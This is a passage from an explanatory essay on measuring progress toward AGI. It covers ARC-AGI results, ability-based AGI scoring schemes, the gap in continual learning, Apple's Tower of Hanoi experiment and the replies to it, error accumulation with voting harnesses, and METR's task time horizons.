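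Astra did do something like what Chollet proposed, though nobody designed it to. It invented a compact notation for each game and used it to record objects, rules and plans, almost as a programmer would. In a separate test where it could run code, it wrote three programs for the maze game, one to find routes, one to fight guards and one to predict the patrols.

No comparable innovation is publicly known between o3 and Astra. Over that period the best score on ARC-AGI-2 rose from about 3 per cent to over 90, and the best score on ARC-AGI-3 rose from 0.5 per cent to 62.7 under the standard conditions. Solving unfamiliar puzzles seems to have taken one new idea, from the same line of research as the language models, and then a great deal of refinement. OpenAI could have used an undisclosed method in Astra, but nothing in ARC Prize's account of the results requires one.

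### What training on similar puzzles explains

Part of the improvement may have come from the kind of training Chollet warned about. A developer can ask a model to invent new ARC puzzles, have it solve them, check the answers automatically and train it on the successful reasoning. After millions of rounds, few puzzles would be unfamiliar to the model. ARC Prize believes that developers of the leading models did something like this for ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, intentionally or not.

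Its evidence comes from a test of Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think. Models receive ARC puzzles as grids of numbers, and the prompt did not mention ARC or say which number stands for which colour. Yet in its reasoning the model correctly called 3 green and 6 magenta. This shows that it had seen ARC material in training, unsurprisingly, since Chollet published most of the original puzzles, but not that it had practised on millions of similar ones, or how much lower its score would otherwise have been.

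A small system shows more clearly how much such practice can achieve. Cognizant's *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* (2026) describes a network with 75 million weights, tiny by current standards, that learned from ARC data alone. It solved about 76 per cent of the public ARC-AGI-1 puzzles after about four hours on a single chip, including training. It cannot do anything else, so a very narrow system can reach a score that would have seemed a sign of general intelligence in 2019. The same approach solved only 17 per cent of ARC-AGI-2. Practice on a much larger scale might close that gap, but a high score on the harder test is more difficult to reach this way.

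ARC Prize made ARC-AGI-3 even harder to prepare for by publishing only 25 of the 135 games and using mostly different mechanics in the hidden ones. It also checked that the games differed, using a test in the spirit of Chollet's theory. If one program could solve two games and was less than half as long as two separate solutions combined, the games were probably too similar.

Even so, developers had six months between the test's release and Astra's result, and outsiders cannot check what OpenAI trained the model on. The number of actions a player needs reflects its experience in the game, E in Chollet's formula, but not its prior knowledge, P. Practice on thousands of similar games would raise P and reduce the number of actions needed, so the fact that Astra needed fewer actions than people does not prove that it is more intelligent by Chollet's definition. Many of the human players had presumably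 played video games before too, and nobody has measured P for them or for Astra.

### What remains unsolved

*GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's announcement of the model, quotes Greg Kamradt of ARC Prize calling it a "meaningful step change". In ARC Prize's account, which Chollet reviewed, Kamradt wrote that Astra is progress towards generalization but that ARC Prize does not claim it is AGI. ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. The games cover a small sample of such skills. They have fixed rules and definite goals, and nothing happens by chance, whereas a person starting a new job may have to decide what the goal is and cope with rules that change.

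In spring 2026 ARC Prize had a more specific theory of what was missing, which was that reasoning models can automate work only where they already know enough about the field and can get exact feedback on whether an answer is correct. The mathematical proofs of October and November fit this theory well. Astra's success at the games counts against the knowledge requirement, unless OpenAI had trained it on similar games. It doesn't count against the feedback requirement, because a game always shows when the player has completed a level.

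Each time models have caught up with a version of ARC, its designers have made a harder one. They say the series measures the remaining gap between AI and people, and so has to keep changing. This makes it useful to researchers, but no score on it could convince its designers that the gap had closed. Chollet did make one testable claim in 2019, though he called it highly speculative. He suggested that a system with human-level ability at ARC would be able to do a wide range of tasks that normally require human intelligence. Cognizant's network is strong evidence against this, at least for the original puzzles. The result comes close to what Chollet feared, which was a repeat of what happened with chess, where people had hoped that a champion program would have to be generally intelligent.

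ARC Prize is now considering how to test open-ended innovation and recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems make better AI systems. Case and Danger already refer to the test of open-ended innovation as ARC-AGI-4. The test will be difficult to design because all three existing versions depend on a right answer or a winning position that the designers know in advance, whereas a real innovation would be something they had not thought of.

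## Scoring models against human abilities, and the gap in long-term learning

ARC tests one ability in depth, whereas psychologists measure people's intelligence with many short tests of different abilities. In October 2025, 33 researchers, including Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of neural networks, and Gary Marcus, one of the technology's best-known critics, proposed grading AI the same way. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as a system at least equal to a well-educated adult in "cognitive versatility and proficiency". The paper gives GPT-5 a score of 57 per cent, with no points for storing new memories.

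### Ten abilities from human intelligence tests

The list of abilities comes from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory of human intelligence. Psychologists developed the theory by factor analysis: they gave people many tests and looked for scores that rise and fall together. For example, if people who do well on one vocabulary test also tend to do well on others, all of those tests probably draw on a single ability. Almost all the major intelligence tests that clinicians give to individuals now follow the theory.

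Hendrycks and colleagues adapted it into ten abilities worth ten points each, and they count a system that scores all 100 points as AGI. They left out physical skills.

| Ability | What it includes | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Common sense, science, history, culture | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Comprehension, composition, correct usage | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Arithmetic to calculus | 4 | 10 |
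| On-the-spot reasoning | New problems, planning, other people's beliefs | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Holding and changing information in mind | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | Retaining new information | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | Recalling knowledge quickly and accurately | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Understanding and making images and video | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Speech, rhythm, music | 0 | 6 |
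| Speed | Doing simple tasks quickly | 3 | 3 |
| Total | | 27 | 57 |

In the storage tests, the system must recall something from an earlier occasion, such as the name of a person it met yesterday or the plot of last weekend's film. In one test, it must format a balance sheet by a standard that the user explained earlier in the week. Neither model earned any points for storage. On retrieval, both earned four of the six points for fluency and none of the four for avoiding invented facts.

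These scores are approximate because Hendrycks and colleagues describe the tasks and give examples but don't supply a fixed set of questions, so graders can reach different totals. Full marks also require mastery of everything tested, which many well-educated adults lack. One sample question is about the molecular geometry of sulfur tetrafluoride. GPT-5's score of 57 per cent therefore does not mean that it has 57 per cent of an educated adult's ability.

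In August 2026, Hendrycks and colleagues' website for the definition still gave scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5. The advances described in earlier sections would hardly change GPT-5's score. It already had full marks in mathematics, so a proof of the Riemann hypothesis would add nothing. ARC puzzles count as on-the-spot reasoning, and a perfect score in that category would add three points, raising GPT-5's total to 60 at most.

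### What an average hides

A system with full marks on nine abilities and zero on the tenth averages 90 per cent, but its lowest score and its geometric mean (the tenth root of the product of the ten scores) are both zero. Hendrycks and colleagues write that a system scoring 90 per cent with no long-term storage would suffer from a kind of amnesia, and they recommend publishing all ten scores as well as the total. They also compare a mind to an engine that is only as good as its weakest part, which is an argument against their own method of adding up the points.

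Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, proposed a stricter total based on the generalized mean

M(p) = ((s₁^p + s₂^p + … + s₁₀^p) / 10)^(1/p)

where s₁ to s₁₀ are the ten scores. With p = 1 this is the ordinary average. As p falls, strong abilities make up less and less for weak ones. The formula approaches the geometric mean as p nears 0, and the minimum as p becomes very negative. Fourati averages M(p) over all values of p from −1 to 1. GPT-4's score drops from 27 to 7 per cent, and GPT-5's drops from 58 (he starts one point above the published total) to 24. The system with nine perfect abilities and one missing would get a little under 40.

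Fourati replaces each zero with a millionth of full marks, because the formula is undefined at zero when p is negative. This is why he reports a geometric mean of 16 per cent for GPT-5, although the true value is 0. With a replacement a million times smaller, the reported mean would have been about 4 per cent. The overall score of 24 per cent is less sensitive to the replacement, and would fall only to about 22 per cent if the zeros were kept.

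*An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI* (2025) combines the scores on its axes with a weighted geometric mean, so a zero on any axis makes the whole score zero.

A heavy penalty for gaps makes the result depend on how finely the testers divide the abilities. GPT-5 earned 70 per cent of the points for on-the-spot reasoning, but Fourati shows that the geometric mean of its scores on the five parts of that ability is under 6 per cent, because it failed at adaptation. That part tests whether the model can infer an unstated sorting rule from feedback, and it is worth one of the original hundred points. A strict rule also misjudges some people. A deaf professor might score close to zero on auditory processing without lacking general intelligence.

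A sensible penalty would depend on how much a gap interferes with other work. The professor can read and sign, but an assistant that retained nothing would be at a disadvantage in almost any job lasting more than a day.

Fourati supports his measure by noting that two versions of GPT-5 scored about 10 and 18 per cent on ARC-AGI-2, much closer to 24 than to 58. This is weak support, since there is no reason to expect percentages on such different scales to match. The scores probably no longer match either, because GPT-5.6 Sol solved over 90 per cent of ARC-AGI-2, while no model without long-term storage can reach 40 on Fourati's scale.

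Aguilera Briones reads the definition as requiring human parity on every ability, which also removes the need to choose a formula. On this reading, GPT-5 fails whatever its average. A practical advantage is that a company cannot pass by picking the tests its model is good at, because psychologists fixed the list of abilities before anyone was arguing about AI.

### DeepMind's profile of ten faculties

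Burnell and colleagues at Google DeepMind don't give a total score. They object that earlier efforts, including this one, miss parts of human cognition and lack robust comparisons with people. Their March 2026 framework has eight basic faculties: perception, generation (producing text, speech or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition and executive functions such as planning. Two more, problem solving and social cognition, combine the others. They want testers to record speed for every task, but they don't count it as a faculty because it depends partly on hardware.

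The tasks should be secret so that developers cannot train on them, and independent auditors should check them. A representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education does the same tasks with the same instructions and tools. The system's score for each faculty is the percentage of these adults it outperforms.

Burnell and colleagues describe a system above the human median on all ten faculties as matching at least half of the sample. Such a system would be more impressive than that, because few people are above the median on all ten. If the faculties were unrelated, only one person in 1,024 would be. People who do well on one faculty tend to do well on others, but even if scores were normally distributed with a correlation of 0.5 between every pair of faculties, the share would be only one in 11.

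The three profiles in the paper describe imaginary systems, and the framework came without results for real ones. DeepMind held a Kaggle competition to create tests for the five faculties it considered least well covered by existing ones: learning, metacognition, attention, executive functions and social cognition. Burnell and colleagues offered $200,000 in prizes, including four grand prizes of $25,000 each.

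One grand prize went to GAUGE, a test of metacognition described in Eros Innovation's *Eros GenAI Researchers Win Grand Prize* (2026). It measures how accurately a model judges its own confidence and whether it declines to answer when unsure. A model could judge its confidence accurately and still give confident answers to questions it had rated as doubtful. The researchers tried GAUGE on eight leading models, using questions on mathematics, logic and facts. The announcement is the company's own publicity and gives no scores, so it doesn't show how well the models did.

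DeepMind followed this on 24 November with Humanity's First Exam, a set of 544 prompts that tests whether models answer simple everyday questions correctly every time. Rojas (2026), in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*, reports that the exam came with another competition, worth $50,000, to find tasks that the best models still fail. Testing for consistency exposes weaknesses that a single attempt usually misses. A model that gets a question right 95 per cent of the time has only about a 60 per cent chance of getting it right ten times in a row.

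### Whether human categories fit machines

These uneven abilities are often called "jagged intelligence". Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, used the term in February 2026 for models that win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad but also make elementary mistakes, according to Observer's *DeepMind’s Demis Hassabis Warns AGI Remains Years Away Despite A.I. Breakthroughs* (2026). He thinks developers must fix this unevenness before they reach AGI, and he expected reaching it to take five to eight years.

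AI models can succeed at one task and fail at a very similar one. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) describes how a small change in wording or formatting can turn a right answer into a wrong one. It cites a field experiment by Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues (2023), in which AI improved management consultants' work on some realistic tasks and made it worse on others that looked similar.

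Jaggedness is a problem for any test borrowed from psychology. An examiner can learn a lot from a short test because a person who does well on it usually does well at related things. A machine's good result on one task is a poorer guide to its performance on others. GPT-5, for example, combines perfect mathematics with no long-term storage, which is almost unknown among educated people. Burnell and colleagues concede that some human categories may not matter for machines. They add that machines have abilities people lack, such as sensing distance with lasers, and that language models take in text directly without seeing the letters.

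Human tests can also weight skills oddly. The scale of Hendrycks and colleagues gives one point for planning a trip around several constraints and one point for drawing circles quickly with a mouse. The ability to draw circles may reflect something about a person's nervous system, but it is weak evidence of whether a language model is close to AGI.

But the categories do capture something systematic. *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* (2026) estimated eight capabilities for several AI systems and found that the systems had broadly similar strengths and weaknesses, even though their overall levels differed. Factual memory, language and social cognition were among the strongest capabilities, while planning actions and object permanence (understanding that things still exist when out of sight) were among the weakest. The profiles would probably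 differ more between systems if the categories were meaningless for machines. Their similarity suggests that the profile comes from methods and data that the developers share.

*Cognitive Dark Matter* (2026) argues that models fall short on some human abilities, including metacognition and lifelong learning, because these leave little trace in training data. It adds that current benchmarks hardly measure them. It also includes social reasoning among these abilities, which fits poorly with the workplace profiles. It proposes training models on large neuroscience datasets, which don't yet exist. For most of the abilities, this would mean applying the same method to a new kind of data. Lifelong learning would need more than new data, because a model whose weights are fixed after training can't store new lessons in them, even if it was trained on perfect examples of lifelong learning.

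### Why deployed models stay frozen

Hassabis describes today's models as "kind of frozen and put out into the world". Developers have practical reasons for freezing them. Millions of customers share one set of weights, so a lesson from one firm's documents could affect, or leak into, another firm's answers. Safety test results apply only to the version tested. Users may also teach a model bad behavior. Microsoft's chatbot Tay, which learned from its users, was posting abuse within a day of its release in 2016.

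A more basic difficulty is that training a network on something new can destroy what it learned before, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. This can happen even in a network with only two weights, whose output is w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. If the network has learned to output 2 for the input (1, 0), with w₁ = 2 and w₂ = 0, it will also output 2 for the input (1, 1). If it is then trained to output 0 for (1, 1), ordinary training lowers both weights by the same amount, to 1 and −1, because both inputs are 1. The output for (1, 1) is now correct, but the output for (1, 0) has changed from 2 to 1.

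Training on the two examples together would have found the weights 2 and −2, which give the right answer for both. Developers therefore mix old material with new when they update a model, which works but makes each update large and expensive.

Networks can also become worse at learning. In a 2024 paper in Nature, Shibhansh Dohare, Richard Sutton and colleagues trained networks on a long series of tasks, each of which involved telling two kinds of image apart. Accuracy fell from 89 per cent on an early task to 77 per cent on the 2,000th, about what a network with no hidden layers achieves. They largely prevented the decline with a small change to the standard method, continually resetting a few of the least-used units to random values. They did not test this on a network as large as a modern language model.

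### Contexts, notes and retrieval

Three methods can substitute for lasting changes to a model's weights. The model can keep earlier material in its context, the text it reads before each reply. It can write notes for later. The harness can also use retrieval, which means searching a store of documents and adding the most relevant passages to the context.

Hendrycks and colleagues call such workarounds "capability contortions", in which a system uses a strength to cover for a weakness. They argue that long contexts take a lot of computation, strain the model's attention and cannot hold weeks of accumulated experience. The standard transformer compares each token with every earlier one, so a context ten times as long needs about a hundred times as many comparisons.

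Notes are cheaper than the full history but lose information. Astra did better at repairing faulty greenhouses and data centres when it could see the full history, and its best score on the ARC-AGI-3 games rose from 62.7 to 99.9 per cent when the harness preserved its reasoning. Better context management therefore helps a lot within a single task.

Carrying lessons from one task to another is harder. Astra invented efficient notations for the ARC games, but 虎嗅网's *GPT-6已经这么强，为什么我们还不肯叫它AGI？* (2026), a Chinese commentary, points out that Astra discards each one after use and cannot build on it in later tasks. A person who found a good way to map one maze would use it to start the next. The harness could save Astra's notations, but someone or something would then have to recognise which were worth saving and when they applied.

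Retrieval has a similar weakness. It usually finds passages that resemble the question, but the useful lesson may not resemble it. For example, a search about whether to take out a loan could easily miss a bookkeeper's note that a client always pays late in August.

Notes are also limited to what the model can put into words, so they are subject to Denning's problem of tacit knowledge. A note can record that a customer prefers short emails, but it is much less likely to pass on the judgement a good negotiator acquires over a hundred meetings. Training avoids this problem by storing skill in the weights.

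Whether notes and retrieval should count as memory depends on the test. Burnell and colleagues want to examine the whole system, including its built-in tools, and ask only how well it keeps track of information over time. A system that was very good at saving and finding notes could therefore do well. Hendrycks and colleagues regard search as no substitute for integrated memory, but many of their storage tests don't require integrated memory. A system that saved and searched its conversations could, for example, recall an address from earlier in the day.

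### Whether continual learning needs a new idea

Continual learning means acquiring lasting knowledge and skills after training has ended. Sutton argues that it requires a different approach, in which machines learn from the results of their own actions for as long as they run, with no separate training phase. On this view, a language model with added memory would still have the wrong design.

Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, is less radical. He told Dwarkesh Patel in October 2025 that you cannot tell a model something and expect it to remember, and he listed this among several defects that would take about a decade to fix. He called the problems difficult but tractable, which could mean either many improvements to known methods or one breakthrough. Hassabis also named continual learning and long-term planning as hurdles, but in the remarks Observer reported, he did not say that continual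 learning needs a new principle.

Dario Amodei has argued that the gap may matter less than critics suppose. In a July 2025 interview with the journalist Alex Kantrowitz, he said that language models could have very large economic effects even if nobody solved continual learning, and that developers could make contexts much longer. But a tool can transform the economy without being AGI. Some people go further and say that AGI is already here. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) quotes Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, as saying "I do think we're there" after Astra's release, and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia as saying that AGI had arrived. It notes that neither gave a definition or a test, so we can't tell whether they think Astra's memory is good enough for AGI or that AGI doesn't need memory.

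Developers already know ways to change a model's weights after release. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest a memory based on LoRA, a technique from 2021 that leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small addition to them. A layer of a large model might have 100 million weights in a grid of 10,000 by 10,000. LoRA adds the product of two thin grids, one 10,000 by 8 and the other 8 by 10,000, which together have only 160,000 weights. Each customer could have a separate addition, which would keep what the model learns from one firm separate from what it learns from another. If this were enough, the worst gap on their scale would close without a conceptual breakthrough.

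It is not yet clear that this would be enough. Adam Zweiger, Jyothish Pari and colleagues at MIT tested a related approach in *Self-Adapting Language Models* (2025). Their model read a passage, wrote out its implications and trained on what it had written, using LoRA. They used reinforcement learning to train it to write the material that helped most. They then tested how well it could answer questions about the passage without seeing it again. The model got 32.7 per cent right before any training on the passage, 33.5 per cent after training on the passage alone, and 47 per cent after training on its own material.

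So a model can store new facts in its weights using a combination of familiar methods, and it learns them much better when it first generates their implications. But it still got more than half the questions wrong, and when the researchers trained it on one passage after another, it gradually forgot the earlier ones. Developers avoid this in ordinary training by mixing in old data, but few could afford to do that every time a user corrects a mistake.

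Developers also have a slower method: training a new model every few months. They can use some of the failures seen in use to shape the next version, although the released model itself doesn't learn. This works for widespread problems, such as a common programming error. It does little for an assistant that needs to know by Thursday what its employer decided on Monday. Such knowledge is also usually private, so it may never reach the developer.

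Testing systems over time would make the disagreement easier to settle. Testers could put an AI system and a newly hired person in the same job for three months, then compare how much each had improved since the first week. Repeating the AI's final week without its notes would show how much of its improvement depended on them. If a model with fixed weights and good notes improved as much as the person did, Sutton's objection would matter much less in practice. If the model stopped improving after a few days while the person kept getting better, longer contexts would be an unconvincing answer to that objection.

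## Apple's puzzle experiment and the length of tasks models can finish

A job that lasts for months requires a long run of correct steps as well as a good memory. In June 2025 six researchers at Apple reported in *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025) that reasoning models failed completely at puzzles above a certain size, even when the prompt explained how to solve them. They suggested that current approaches may be meeting "fundamental barriers to generalizable reasoning". Critics replied within days that the experiment was flawed. The dispute has since produced good evidence on why AI systems break down on long tasks.

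### Four puzzles

Shojaee and colleagues chose puzzles that they could make harder by adding pieces, without changing the rules, and used a simulator to check every move. The best known puzzle is the Tower of Hanoi, in which a stack of disks stands on the first of three pegs, with the largest at the bottom. The solver must move the stack to the third peg, one disk at a time, without ever putting a disk on a smaller one. All the other disks have to move to the middle peg before the largest can move, and then move again to sit on top of it. Each extra disk therefore doubles the number of moves needed and adds one.

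| Puzzle | Task | Shortest solution |
|---|---|---|
| Tower of Hanoi | Move n disks to another peg | 2^n − 1 moves |
| Checker Jumping | Make n red and n blue checkers in a row change sides | (n + 1)² − 1 moves |
| River Crossing | Ferry n actors and their agents over a river, never leaving an actor with a rival agent unless the actor's own agent is there | 11 moves for three pairs |
| Blocks World | Rearrange n blocks from two stacks into one | Roughly proportional to n |

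The experiment compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without its reasoning mode. It also compared DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, with DeepSeek-V3, which answers directly, and included OpenAI's o3-mini. Each model attempted each puzzle size 25 times without tools, and the Claude and DeepSeek models could write up to 64,000 tokens.

On easy puzzles, the models without reasoning did at least as well as the reasoning models and wrote less. On puzzles of medium difficulty, the reasoning models did better. On hard puzzles, both kinds scored zero. Claude with reasoning was almost perfect at the Tower of Hanoi with five disks, which takes 31 moves, but the reasoning models began to collapse at seven or eight disks, which take 127 and 255 moves. R1 solved 18 per cent of the eight-disk puzzles and collapsed at nine disks.

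As the puzzles grew, the models at first wrote more reasoning. Near the point where their accuracy collapsed, they began to write less, although most were still far below the token limit. Shojaee and colleagues took this as a sign that giving such models more room to reason would not help beyond a certain difficulty.

The number of moves does not fully explain the failures. Claude failed at River Crossing with three pairs, typically making its first mistake by the fourth of 11 moves, yet it made more than 100 correct moves in the Tower of Hanoi with ten disks. Shojaee and colleagues suspect that models had seen few of the larger River Crossing puzzles in training. Claude also went wrong sooner in the Tower of Hanoi when it had 12 disks, making its first mistake before move 50.

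In the result that attracted most attention, the models failed at about the same puzzle sizes even when the prompt included the solution procedure, although following a procedure should be easier than discovering one. For the Tower of Hanoi, this suggests that the difficulty lay in carrying out the steps. The same test on Checker Jumping is less informative because the procedure in that prompt was only to try every legal move and back up from dead ends, so the model still had to search for the solution.

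### Output limits and impossible puzzles

*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), most of which Claude Opus wrote, was the most widely discussed reply. It identified a clear mistake in the first version of the experiment. The River Crossing puzzles with more than five pairs had no solution because the boat held only three people, yet models got zero for not solving them.

*Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) gives the general rule that a boat for three can get at most five pairs across the river. A boat for four can get any number across, because one pair can stay aboard and ferry the other pairs one at a time.

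Lawsen also calculated that a move takes about ten tokens to write. Thirteen disks require 8,191 moves, or about 82,000 tokens, so no model could have written out the answer within the 64,000-token limit.

Shojaee and colleagues removed the River Crossing puzzles with six or more pairs and the Tower of Hanoi puzzles with more than 12 disks. Their main result still held, because models were failing at three pairs and at eight disks, and the full list of moves for eight disks takes only about 2,600 tokens. Lawsen acknowledges that models failed well before the token limit, and suggests that they cut their answers short to avoid writing too much. That may explain some failures and the shorter reasoning. But a model that only stopped early would leave a list of legal moves, and Shojaee and colleagues found wrong moves early in the lists.

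Lawsen then asked several models for a short program that prints the solution for 15 disks. They nearly always wrote a correct one, although he ran too few trials for reliable statistics. The models could evidently produce the method, but this program is a standard textbook exercise, so they may have reproduced it from their training data.

Shojaee and colleagues object to such tests, citing Searle's Chinese room and arguing that a student who uses software to do integrals has not shown that she understands integration. But the claim at issue is about what current methods can do, and those methods include tools. Their more relevant objection is that a model that cannot follow simple steps reliably may not be able to coordinate tools on a complex job either.

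### How errors accumulate

The Tower of Hanoi with ten disks takes 1,023 moves. If a model gets each move right with probability 0.999, independently of the others, it solves the whole puzzle 36 per cent of the time (0.999^1023). At 0.9999 it succeeds 90 per cent of the time, although the two models would score almost the same on a test of single moves.

The same arithmetic gives the longest task that a model can complete with a chosen probability s. If p is its accuracy per step, the number of steps is

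H = ln(s) / ln(p)

For a 50 per cent chance of success, H is 69 steps if the model gets each step right 99 per cent of the time, 693 steps at 99.9 per cent and 6,931 at 99.99 per cent. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) uses this formula to argue that slow progress on short tests can hide rapid progress on long tasks.

In a 2023 talk, Yann LeCun had drawn the opposite lesson from the same arithmetic. He argued that models that generate one token at a time are "doomed", because every token carries some risk of leaving the set of correct answers. If that risk were 1 per cent, an answer of 1,000 tokens would almost never be right. *Language Models Do Hard Arithmetic Tasks Easily* (2024) reports that he described such models as "exponentially diverging diffusion processes".

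LeCun's calculation assumes that each token carries the same risk of error, that errors are independent, and that the model never corrects them. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) disputes the first assumption, arguing that errors concentrate in a few key tokens. If 50 tokens in a 1,000-token answer each carry a 1 per cent risk and the rest carry almost none, the answer will be right about 60 per cent of the time.

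Reasoning models also correct some of their errors. *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (2026) found that they recovered from failures two to three times as often as ordinary models on tests that reward step-by-step work, but less often on one test of logic. If a model repairs 90 per cent of its errors before they do any damage, it can complete tasks about ten times as long. The chance of success still falls exponentially with length, but far more slowly. LeCun's argument therefore shows that a model with a fixed rate of uncorrected errors will fail at some length, but not that this length is short or that developers cannot extend it.

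Errors can also depend on each other in a way that makes failure more likely than he assumed. Sinha and colleagues gave models a dictionary that assigned numbers to common words. In each turn, the model received a word, looked up its number and added that number to a running total. The task required no planning or outside knowledge. Nearly all the models got the first turn right, but even the best of the first group, Qwen3-32B answering without reasoning, had less than a 50% chance of completing 15 turns without a mistake.

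The models became less accurate as the task went on. To find out why, Sinha and colleagues replaced some of the earlier answers in the record with wrong ones. The more errors the record contained, the more new errors the models made. This is a natural result of training a network to continue text, since a record full of errors is likely to continue with another error. Larger models were more accurate with long records, but errors in the record affected them no less.

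Reasoning before each answer removed this effect. Qwen3 models with reasoning turned on were just as accurate at turn 100 even when every earlier answer in the record was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning trains models to produce the right answer instead of a likely continuation. As with the ARC puzzles, reasoning solved a problem that increasing model size had not.

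Sinha and colleagues also measured how many additions a model could do in a single turn and still be right at least 80 per cent of the time. Without written reasoning, none of the models they tried could do more than six. With it, Gemini 2.5 Pro did 120, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and GPT-5 2,176. If GPT-5's errors were independent, that would be about one error in 10,000 additions. The task is easier than the Tower of Hanoi in one respect, because a model can add the numbers in any order, so it does not need a single unbroken chain of steps.

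*A model of errors in transformers* (2026) tested models on the Tower of Hanoi, labelling the disks in random order so that memorised solutions would not help. Accuracy collapsed as it had in Apple's experiment, and the decline matched what a build-up of small random errors would produce. This is further evidence that the models had the right method but could not carry it out reliably for long enough.

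### Splitting the task and voting on each step

In November 2025 a system solved the Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks, making 1,048,575 moves without a mistake. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) describes the system, which used GPT-4.1 mini, a small model that does not reason before it answers. The harness made a separate request for every move. Each request contained only the strategy, the current position and the previous move, so the model was never given a long record of its own work. It returned the next move and the new position.

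The harness repeated each request until one answer was k votes ahead of every other. If the model is right with probability p and all its mistakes are the same wrong answer, the vote picks the right answer with probability

1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k)

With p = 0.99 and k = 4, the vote goes wrong about once in 100 million steps, so the chance of a perfect million-step solution is about 99 per cent. Without voting, it would be practically zero. The necessary lead grows with the logarithm of the number of steps, so a much longer task needs only a few more votes per step.

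Meyerson and colleagues needed a lead of three votes. They also discarded answers that were very long or in the wrong format, because these were often signs that the model's reasoning had gone wrong. Even so, one step took 18 rounds of voting.

Voting fails if the model usually makes the same mistake. Pushkin and Abbé (2026) found this in *LEAD*, where they tested newer models on two of Apple's puzzles, supplying the strategy and allowing no tools. GPT-5.2, working one step at a time with voting, never solved Checker Jumping with 15 checkers of each colour, which takes 255 moves. But it solved the puzzle with 16 of each, which takes 288 moves, in 96 per cent of attempts. With 15, it was wrong more than half the time at a few positions, so extra votes did not correct the mistake.

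Pushkin and Abbé then had the model work out eight moves ahead whenever its votes disagreed, and combined overlapping predictions. This raised its success rate from 0 to 100 per cent with 15 checkers, and from 0 to 80 per cent with 17. Different models had trouble with different positions, so the difficulty was not in the puzzle. A harness that combined several models might therefore do better.

Newer networks also seem more reliable without a harness to check their work. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* reports that Astra does much better than earlier models on all the puzzles in a set of tests that allow no written reasoning. *Think Fast* (2026) introduced the tests, which include the Tower of London, a relative of the Tower of Hanoi with three balls and at most seven moves. A puzzle this short can show that single decisions have improved, but not how long Astra can continue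 without a mistake.

Splitting and voting leave the network's error rate per step unchanged, so they only work around the network's own limit. They remove the limit for the whole system, but only on tasks that meet three conditions. Somebody must know how to divide the task, a short description must contain everything the next step needs, and the model must usually get each step right. The Tower of Hanoi meets all three, but writing a history of a war doesn't, because a sentence in the tenth chapter may depend on details scattered through the first nine. Meyerson and colleagues supplied the strategy and the division into steps, and they say that finding good divisions automatically is an open problem.

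None of this required a new principle of learning. Engineers have long used repetition to make reliable systems out of unreliable parts, as in computer memory. An exact check is better than voting where one is available, because it rejects a wrong step no matter how often the model repeats it. Such a check existed for the proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

### METR's time horizon

Most work is less uniform than moving disks. METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI models, measures the length of a task by how long it takes a skilled person. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, timed people with relevant expertise on software tasks that ranged from seconds to many hours. They then gave the same tasks to AI models and fitted a curve to each model's results:

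P = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

P is the chance of success on a task that takes a person time t, and b sets how steeply P falls as tasks get longer. When t = h, P is one half, so h is called the 50 per cent time horizon. A model with a one-hour horizon has a 50 per cent chance of completing a task that takes a person an hour, though the model itself may finish in minutes.

| Model | Date | 50 per cent time horizon |
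|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | March 2026 | At least 16 hours |

Kwa and colleagues found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. With a larger set of tasks, METR (2026) put the doubling time since 2023 at 131 days, or a little over four months. Kwa and colleagues attribute the growth mainly to greater reliability, better reasoning and tool use, and the ability to adapt to mistakes. LeCun's calculation leaves out this ability to adapt. The results also show that models that struggle with puzzles can still coordinate tools, at least for software.

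Most employers would not leave a model alone with a task it fails half the time. The horizon for 80 per cent reliability is much shorter than for 50 per cent. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) gives METR's original figures for Claude 3.7 Sonnet as about 55 minutes at 50 per cent and 20 minutes at 80 per cent.

*Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) considers a simple explanation for such gaps, that an agent has a constant chance of failing in each minute of a task, as a radioactive atom has a constant chance of decaying. The 50 per cent horizon would then be 3.1 times the 80 per cent one. The ratio for Claude 3.7 Sonnet is close to that, at 2.75. But METR's estimates for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026 were 14.5 hours and 63 minutes, a ratio of about 14. (METR later lowered the first figure to about 12 hours.) So Opus failed a fair number of short tasks and completed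 many long ones. Its success evidently depended on what the task involved as well as on its length, which is another sign of a jagged profile.

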